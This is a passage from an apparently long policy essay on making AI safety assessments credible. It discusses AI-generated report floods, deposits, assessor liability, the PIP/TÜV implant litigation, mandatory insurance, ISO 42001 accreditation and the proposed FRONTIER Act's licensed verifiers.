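Now suppose AI doubles the number of valid reports to 20 but raises the total to 1,000. Checking them all would take 3,000 hours, or 150 for each real flaw. If the reviewers still have only 600 hours, they can check 200 reports and should expect to find about four flaws. That is fewer than half as many as before, even though critics have discovered twice as many.

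Relying parties have a similar problem. Suppose half of unsafe AI systems used to receive plausible-looking criticism, compared with 5% of safe ones. Such criticism was strong evidence of danger, because an unsafe system was ten times as likely to receive it. If anyone can now generate it, perhaps 90% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones would receive it, making it only about 1.1 times as likely for an unsafe system. A developer can then dismiss a serious objection as machine-written noise, and outsiders have little reason to disagree. If many AI critics raise no objections, that is also weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests, because they share errors.

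### Deposits, demonstrations and bounties

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little.

Paying only for confirmed flaws does not stop the flood of reports either. The curl project already did this. If a model can write a report for $1 and the report has a 1% chance of winning a $1,000 bounty, the sender makes an average of $9 per report, while the project has to check them all.

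A refundable deposit makes careless reports unprofitable. If senders must put down $20 and lose it when the report is wrong, the careless sender now loses about $11 per report on average. A careful researcher who spends $200 worth of time and has an even chance of being right still gains $290 on average. Opening a new account no longer helps, because every report needs its own deposit.

But a deposit large enough to pay for the checking could deter people whose reports are worth checking. At $100 an hour, three hours of checking cost $300. Somebody with a 10% chance of being right would lose $170 on average by reporting, even if preparing the report took no time. Deterring such people may be acceptable for minor bugs. For a flaw that might let an AI model help start an epidemic, thirty hours of checking per real discovery would be well worth it. A neutral party would also have to rule on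 refunds, because a developer that keeps the deposits gains twice by rejecting a valid report.

Reproducible demonstrations look better where they are possible. A project can require each report to include a short program that triggers the flaw, and can run that program automatically. If each failed demonstration takes six minutes to discard and each of the 20 valid ones still takes three hours, the project can review all 1,000 reports in about 158 hours, or about eight hours per real flaw instead of 150.

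Faults are harder to demonstrate in AI models than in ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A checker has to run a prompt about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. If only a company's staff can use a model, nobody outside the company can demonstrate a fault in it. And a program could not have demonstrated METR's objection to "not yet by a factor of 2", because METR objected to the impression that a true sentence gave.

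A knowledgeable person has to read objections of that kind, so their number must be manageable. The debate experiments suggest some inexpensive rules: limit the length of each objection, ask for one critique instead of many rounds, and have the judge check the critique's claims. A developer could also give a few critics access to its evidence and pay them for each fault that a neutral referee confirms. This would reduce the number of objections and give the critics evidence to quote, but it would work only if the developer could not pick the critics least likely to find faults.

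## Legal liability and insurance as sources of credibility

A critic who exposes a false certificate can damage the assessor's reputation, and a court can make the assessor compensate the people it misled. An assessor that accepts this liability could lose money if its certificate is false, so its signature can be a costly signal even if a language model wrote the report. The strength of the signal depends on how likely victims are to win in court and how much the assessor has to lose.

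### When a false certificate pays

An assessor comes out ahead by signing a false certificate if

gain > d × min(L, A)

where d is the chance of having to pay, L is the damages and A is the value of the assessor's assets. The formula uses the smaller of L and A because nobody can pay more than they own.

Suppose an assessor would gain $2 million in fees and later work by issuing a false certificate, with a 10% chance of being held liable for $1 billion in damages. If the assessor owns $10 million, it can lose only that much, so its expected cost is $1 million and it profits from lying. If it has $500 million to lose, its expected cost is $50 million, which is more than it would gain.

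Higher damages would not deter the smaller assessor, which already stands to lose everything. It would need more than $20 million in assets for the expected cost to exceed the gain, or more than $200 million if the chance of paying were 1%. A 1% chance is plausible for AI, because an unsafe system might have a one in ten chance of causing noticeable harm, and the victims might then have a one in ten chance of tracing that harm to the assessor's mistake and winning in court.

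Economists call people judgment-proof if they could not pay the damages they might owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they may take too little care.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where people who took proper care owe nothing, than under strict liability, where they owe damages however careful they were. For an assessor with $10 million, a thorough audit might cost $250,000 more than a cursory one and cut from 3% to 1% the chance of missing a fault that does $100 million of harm. The thorough audit would save potential victims $2 million on average, far more than its extra cost. Under strict liability, it would reduce the assessor's own expected loss by only 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so the assessor would do the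 cursory audit. Under a negligence rule, the thorough audit would remove the whole 3% risk of losing $10 million, worth $300,000, so the assessor would do it.

A negligence rule works only if courts can later tell whether an audit was thorough, which is harder now that a careless assessor can use AI to produce convincing working papers.

Insurance could put more money behind a certificate, but judgment-proof assessors have little reason to buy it. If the person in Shavell's example insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victim would otherwise bear.

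### What auditors owe to strangers

Most people who rely on a certificate have no contract with the assessor, and courts have long worried about giving all of them a right to sue. The best-known American case concerns the accountants Touche, Niven & Co., who certified the accounts of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., in 1924. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, although Stern was insolvent. A Stern employee had written in $706,843 of fictitious sales, and a junior accountant had included them without checking. A lender called Ultramares relied on one of the copies, lost money when Stern went bankrupt, and won $187,576 from a jury.

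New York's highest court overturned the award. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence. But he held that the accountants owed a duty of care to their client, not to every lender who might see the certificate. Otherwise, he wrote, one slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*). Outsiders could still sue for fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim.

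Nine years earlier, Cardozo had made a public weigher compensate a buyer who overpaid for beans, even though the seller had hired the weigher, because the weigher knew exactly who would rely on the weight. An AI certificate on a company's website is more like Stern's 32 copies, since the certifier doesn't know who will rely on it. Many American states have since extended accountants' duties to limited groups they know will rely on their work, but a similar rule for AI certifiers would still leave out most people who read a public certificate. These limits mainly concern financial losses, and courts are generally more willing to compensate strangers for physical injuries.

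The Securities Act of 1933 gave investors a stronger claim. An auditor that agrees to be named as having certified part of a company's registration statement for a share sale is liable to buyers if that part is materially false. The buyers do not need a contract with the auditor or proof that it was careless. The auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what it certified. An AI safety assessor named in a registration statement might face the same liability for investors' losses, but a person injured by the AI would need a different legal claim.

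### The defence that a rating is an opinion

Credit rating agencies long avoided this kind of liability. They argued that their ratings were opinions about the future and that the US Constitution protected them as it protects newspaper editorials, and several courts agreed. A regulation also exempted the agencies from the Securities Act's liability for experts.

Congress repealed that exemption in 2010. The rating agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. Publicly offered bonds backed by loans needed ratings in those documents, so new sales stalled until the regulator allowed companies to leave the ratings out. Assessors facing more liability may therefore stop signing assessments instead of becoming more careful. AI assessors could do the same, especially while there are so few of them that customers have nobody else to ask.

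The opinion defence does not always work. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. In 2012 an Australian court held Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had bought top-rated securities and lost most of their money. The agency paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its ratings before the financial crisis.

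The US Supreme Court also limited the defence in 2015, in a case about a company's statements to investors. It held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if it omits important facts about how the speaker reached it. By that logic, an AI assessor that wrote "in our opinion the model is safe" could be liable if it did not disclose that it had read only the developer's summary.

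### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed approval from a notified body, a private firm that a government has authorised to certify medical devices. It chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and its silicone implant in 2004.

From late 2002 PIP used a cheaper, unapproved gel in many of its implants. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, and PIP sold nearly a million defective implants, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The company could not pay its victims, so thousands of them sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

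TÜV Rheinland argued that it had certified PIP's quality system, had never tested the implants, and was itself a victim of the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they must take all necessary steps when there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements.

The French litigation therefore depended on what the auditors could have noticed. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but had not falsified the entries for the approved gel, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed that the mismatch justified a surprise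 visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland had argued that comparing the records would be complicated because PIP bought many materials for many products. That argument would be weaker today, since a language model could make the comparison in minutes. Courts may therefore expect a higher standard of care from certifiers. An AI assessor could similarly compare a developer's computing bills with its disclosed training runs.

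French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should compensate women in the breast implant case. One court ordered it to pay millions of euros in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, leaving hundreds of women to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 for lack of proof that they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in 2023 but sent the compensation decision back to a court in Lyon, because the appeal court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for certificates from before the fraud began. In 2024 it confirmed that certifiers can be liable for failing to make inspections that the facts called for, according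 to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts have dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected them. How likely a certifier is to pay for the same mistake therefore depends heavily on where the victim sues.

The sums are also large for a certifier. In February 2023 a French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). These awards may not be typical, but at that average the 13,456 accepted claims would cost about €223 million. If all of the estimated 400,000 victims could claim, the total would be about €6.6 billion. The French rulings make the threat of liability credible for European certifiers. A manufacturer's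 fraud may be no defence for them if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *French PIP/TÜV decision*.

### The case for mandatory insurance

If assessors have too little to lose from being wrong, the job can go to someone with more to lose. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance and that insurers do the assessing. He is responding to bills under which developers would choose and pay licensed verifiers. He expects developers to pick lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. Insurers have a reason to assess risk accurately, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose the client if they exaggerate it.

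Insurers could hire the same experts as any other assessor. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It could do both without judging whether a model is safe. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates, but a large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

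Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in Chicago in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the arrangement he criticises. He argues that UL still works because the people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a reliable safety mark. An AI system might attack a company that never bought it, so the system's customers have less reason to insist on a strict assessor.

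Insurers have promoted safety in other industries too. They have inspected boilers, insured aircraft only if they were airworthy and their pilots were trained, and funded a research institute that rates the safety of American cars. These examples show that insurers can assess risks well, but fires and car crashes happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and some AI harms may be too rare for that.

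A premium is also useful because it is a number, unlike the "very low" in Anthropic's February risk report. An insurer that charges $2 million for $100 million of cover presumably expects to pay out less than $2 million on average, which implies that it puts the chance of a total loss below 2%.

An insurance premium reflects the insurer's chance of having to pay, which can be much lower than the chance of harm. If victims of an AI system win only one case in ten, a 10% chance of harm gives the insurer roughly a 1% chance of having to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause others.

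### Would insurers be good assessors?

Insurance can make policyholders less careful because it reduces their own losses. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe that care, and to weaken them when they cannot. An insurer could easily check whether a developer requires two people to approve a download of its model's weights. It would have more trouble judging whether the developer's staff had looked hard enough for deception by the model. Developers should therefore keep paying part of each loss, as Weil also recommends.

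The insurer also needs to be able to refuse cover. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that after PIP went into liquidation, courts ordered its insurer, Allianz, to compensate victims. Allianz protested that the authorities had forced it to insure PIP and that PIP had deceived it. Allianz had its own money at stake but failed to stop the fraud, perhaps partly because it could not turn PIP away.

Sceptics also doubt that insurers can price harms for which there are no past losses. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. The nuclear example is less reassuring because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for an accident to $560 million, and private insurers covered only $60 million of that. The government covered the rest.

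Competition can also push premiums too low. If five insurers estimate a developer's expected losses at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million, and the true figure is $10 million, the developer will probably buy from the insurer that estimated $6 million. An experienced insurer can allow for this by quoting more than its own estimate. But an insurer may take years to discover that its estimate was wrong. If a large loss has a 1% chance of occurring each year, an insurer that leaves it out of its premiums has about a 90% chance of going ten years without such a loss.

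Catastrophes are the hardest problem, because an insurer may also be unable to pay the full damages. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer with $20 billion would treat an AI disaster of that size as a $20 billion loss, so its premium would reflect about an eight-hundredth of the harm. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

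He suggests several ways to deal with uninsurable risk. Every developer could owe a share of the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American reactor operators do after a nuclear accident. The government could pay losses above a certain level. Courts could impose punitive damages after near misses, when the company still exists to pay them.

Weil argues that ordinary insurance would help even without these additions, because the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. This is convincing for security, since an insurer worried about stolen data will also want strong protection for a model's weights. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because claims over bad advice from a chatbot give an insurer little reason to test whether the model could help someone start an epidemic.

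Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers that cause catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, so developers should be more likely to have to pay. But the institute also says one failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb. Strict liability would not increase what a developer can pay from its assets, so it could not make the developer bear the full cost of such a failure.

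### What insurers cover now

Insurers already sell policies for some smaller AI risks. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurance now covers deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. AIUC, which issues a standard for AI agents, also insures them.

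Many general insurers, by contrast, are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. According to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, large insurers say that they have too little data and that AI losses could be correlated to an unprecedented degree, while specialist insurers think they can manage the risk with narrow definitions and conditions on how clients run their systems.

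Correlated losses can bankrupt an insurer that could safely cover the same number of independent ones. Suppose an insurer has $50 million and 1,000 business clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million AI loss. If the losses are independent, it would pay about $10 million a year, and its payouts would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill.

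An exclusion is therefore poor evidence that a particular system is dangerous. It may show only that the insurer doesn't know how risky the system is, or that too many of its clients depend on the same few models. Exclusions can still have large effects when cover is compulsory. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts that Iran's oil exports fell sharply when ships carrying its oil could not get insurance, because most major oil terminals admit only insured tankers. Mandatory AI insurance would give insurers similar power over developers. Weil accepts this and says that a developer unable to afford its premium should slow down or change course. That makes sense if the premium reflects the developer's conduct, but less sense if insurers are avoiding the whole industry.

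### Certificates that protect the developer

Some lawmakers want certificates to reduce the developer's liability. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in 2026.

Its supporters argued that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to submit to a voluntary assessment, because a developer that followed good expert advice would have some assurance that a jury would not later call it careless.

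Weil objects that a liability shield replaces the incentive to reduce risk in general with an incentive to do whatever earns the certificate. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on a precaution that the certifier doesn't require but that would cut its expected damages by $15 million. It would spend the money under ordinary liability, but with a full shield it would save nothing by doing so, and the people it might harm would bear the risk.

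A shield also makes false certificates more tempting in the formula above. A certificate that saves a developer $30 million in expected damages is worth far more than one that only impresses customers, so the developer can offer a lenient assessor more. The assessor is also less likely to be caught, because lawsuits against developers are one of the main ways internal records become public.

Connecticut is more cautious. Its pilot programme is part of a broader law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to an April legislative analysis of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, with up to five approved verifiers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such schemes, describes the pilot as voluntary for AI companies.

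Under the bill as analysed, a developer can show its certificate to a court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the verifier had approval to assess that kind of harm. The certificate does not count if the developer acted recklessly, gave the verifier materially false information or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also gives no protection against the attorney general or state agencies. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a certified model causes a harm that reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

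This keeps more of the developer's incentive to take care. If showing a certificate halves its chance of losing in court, the $4 million precaution still saves it $7.5 million. Victims could also argue that the certificate was worthless, which might help expose a careless verifier. But the developer still has a reason to choose a lenient verifier, and a jury might give a certificate more weight than it deserves. The pilot should produce evidence on both points, although an evaluation due by the end of 2028 may come too soon to include court cases.

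### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union is making it easier to sue developers. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers an injury, damage to private property or a loss of private data has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

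A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. This should help people harmed by AI systems whose workings nobody outside the company can inspect. Courts must still protect trade secrets, so evidence disclosed in a lawsuit may not become public.

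A safety certificate does not exempt the company from liability under these rules, although it may help show what safety people could reasonably expect. The directive covers manufacturers, importers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not independent certifiers. A victim who wants compensation from a certifier must still rely on national law, as the women with PIP implants did. A company also cannot use the directive to recover purely financial losses from a bad AI system.

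### Why a person or firm has to sign

Under present law, an AI model can't be held liable for a safety assessment it writes, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Its assets in the deterrence formula are zero, so the expected cost of a false certificate is also zero, and any gain would make issuing one worthwhile. Revoking its licence would not help much either, because its operator could run the same model under another name.

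Courts have tended to reject attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A year earlier, a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were allowed to use the tool, but they remained responsible for what they submitted.

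A future law could let an AI system own money and be sued. A reader of its assessments would still need to know who controlled the money and whether losing it would change how the system behaved, because the operator could set up a new assessor with almost no assets whenever the old one lost a case.

Engineering offers a better model. An American engineer who seals a building's plans takes professional responsibility for them, even if other people drew them. Similarly, a named person or firm could sign for an assessment done by an AI model. The signer would need the time and skill to check the work. In Delve's case, DeepDelver alleged that audit firms signed without checking. A firm with almost no assets would also be a poor choice, because it could pay little if held liable.

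Requiring every signer to have large assets or insurance would exclude some good assessors, a drawback Shavell notes for such requirements in general. METR could not pay for a disaster it failed to foresee, but because it takes no fee from Anthropic, it has less to gain from a false certificate than a commercial firm would. A sensible rule might let such groups publish findings without insurance but require financial backing for any certificate that gives a developer legal protection. That certificate should state who signed it, how much money backs it and who can claim that money if the certificate is wrong.

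## Standards, accreditation and licences for certifiers

Most people who see a certificate know nothing about the firm that signed it, so standards systems have another body vouch for the firm. A committee writes the requirements, an accreditation body approves certifiers, and the certifiers approve companies. A reader who trusts the accreditation body, a meta-expert in Goldman's terms, can then rely on hundreds of certifiers without investigating any of them.

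### The chain behind an ISO 42001 certificate

Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows how standards, accreditation and certification fit together. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published the standard in December 2023. National standards bodies send delegations to the organisations' joint AI committee and vote on the final text. A standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The American accreditation body ANAB then accredited Schellman as a certifier, and Schellman certified Anthropic.

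Accreditation bodies read a certifier's files and send people to watch its auditors at work. Under ISO's general rules, a firm that helped a company set up its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for firms that certify against ISO 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how to set the length of an audit. Anthropic and AWS obtained their first ISO 42001 certificates before these rules existed.

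Developers pay the certifiers, and the certifiers pay the accreditation bodies. Each EU country has a single non-profit accreditation body, so certifiers have little chance to shop around. In the United States several bodies compete, and a lenient one could win business much as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under an international agreement, with no higher authority overseeing them.

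### What the certificate covers

An ISO 42001 audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's policies and plans, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and testing systems before release. A company can leave out a control if it gives a reason.

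None of these controls sets a pass mark for a model. Each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both qualify. For the earlier claim about nerve agents, the auditor might confirm that the developer made somebody responsible for this risk, ran a test, recorded the result and decided what to do about it. The auditor would not normally repeat the test or judge whether the result was good enough.

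The certificate is therefore direct evidence about procedures and only indirect evidence about models. If 60% of developers with safe models held one and 50% of developers with unsafe models did, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and seeing the certificate would raise confidence in a model's safety from 80% to 83%. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI, but older management standards give some idea of how closely procedures and performance are correlated.

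### Do certified companies perform better?

The best-studied example is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Like ISO 42001, it requires a company to have a system for managing its effects but sets no limits on them. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities legally classified as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the analysis controlled for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

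But certified facilities vary a lot around that average. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that those that had implemented ISO 14001 well performed better than those that had implemented it poorly. Both kinds hold the same certificate, so an outsider cannot tell them apart.

Results for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, are more mixed. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared certified Californian companies with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs did not. Terlaak and King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and also found faster growth after certification. Operational improvements did not explain the growth, which was greater where buyers had trouble judging suppliers. Buyers evidently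 valued the certificate whether or not the factory had improved.

A study of the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 is probably the most relevant to AI. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used government injury data to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, and workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek it. A workplace that would otherwise have had ten injuries a year would have about eight. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is far too small for certification to show that a particular workplace is safe.

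None of these studies assigned certificates at random, so companies that sought one may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. All of them also counted frequent events. ISO 42001 may reduce ordinary failures, such as a chatbot leaking customer data, by a similar amount. Its effect on rare catastrophes would be much harder to detect, and procedures that prevent ordinary failures might not prevent catastrophes.

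### Who writes the standards

Standards committees depend on people whose employers can spare them for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined the European committee on AI standards in January 2025. Of its 143 members, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. Companies know how their systems work, and a standard written without them might be unworkable. But companies also benefit from requirements that they already meet or that they can meet with paperwork instead of changing the product.

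The European committee's work has legal force because, under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. This presumption applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The makers of most high-risk systems can check their own compliance without an outside certifier. An ISO 42001 certificate is not enough, because ISO 42001 lets companies set their own objectives, while the Act requires them to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

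The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it and released its draft on quality management for public comment only in October 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. General-purpose models like Claude have a separate code of practice, so even finished standards would provide little information about the most capable models.

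### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Private companies can write standards faster. AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, launched one called AIUC-1 in 2025. It mainly addresses business customers' fears about agents, such as leaked data, invented answers and unauthorised actions. Unlike ISO 42001, it requires technical tests of the product. Desai describes the joint offering with the accountants' body AICPA as combining these tests with a SOC 2 examination.

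A SOC 2 report and a test of the agent cover different weaknesses, since the report shows little about how the agent behaves and the test shows little about who can read the customer's files. But a SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the firm that signs it, as the accusations against Delve suggest.

Almost everyone involved earns money when more companies seek certification. AIUC owns the standard and sells the insurance, and the AICPA's members charge for examinations. Desai, whose firm also sells AI assurance, calls the offering a promising step. AIUC's insurance business is the most reassuring interest, because the company loses money when an agent it insures behaves badly. That incentive is weaker for certified agents that AIUC does not insure, and for harms larger than its policies cover.

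### Three proposals for approving certifiers

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. This nonprofit would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels, with speciality endorsements. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC and Fathom. Many of the proposal's supporters therefore work for organisations that might gain from it, though they also know better than most people how AI audits go wrong.

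*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits would soon be out of date and could do harm by giving false assurance. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, as safety bodies do in industries such as aviation, and would look at a developer's safety culture and development process as well as the finished model. The board would address a problem that accreditation alone cannot solve, which is that AI has few accepted audit methods for an accreditation body to check auditors against.

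The third proposal, "regulatory markets", relies on competition. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, put it forward in 2019. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

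The auditor of auditors that Brundage proposes could catch careless work soon after an audit, because its inspectors would look at the evidence. In Hadfield's regulatory market, the government would learn most from outcomes, which for catastrophic risks may come too late or never. Such a market would therefore also need some kind of inspection.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed licensing proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. Its predecessor, a discussion draft from June, would have given that job to the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

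It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets different duties for large and very large developers. The financial thresholds apply to a developer's previous 36 months.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside assessor | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | The same, plus a licensed verifier |
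| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

An ISO 42001 auditor mostly asks the question that applies to large developers. The question for very large developers is much harder, because the bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

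The verifier would have the right to see unredacted records and interview staff, and its assessments would cover models the developer uses only internally. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad one. The public would see a redacted version, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought too broad. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

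King, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses assessors instead of writing technical standards into law, so methods could improve without another vote in Congress. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes such schemes, makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

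The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer is to blame for not applying it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable one.

The bill, however, makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. A verifier's main financial risk would therefore be losing its licence. If the licence is worth $30 million in future profits and a lenient report is worth $2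 million, the threat of revocation deters leniency only if the chance of losing the licence is above about 7%. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it also removes most of the liability that could make their reports credible.

Developers would also choose their own verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. The most useful safeguard may be the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. Similar surprise re-checks in Gujarat seem to have made auditors more accurate. But the bill would not require the Under Secretary to order extra assessments, or to assign them to a different verifier.

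### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still before the main one, Energy and Commerce, in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for the committee to amend it and vote on it in September. By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

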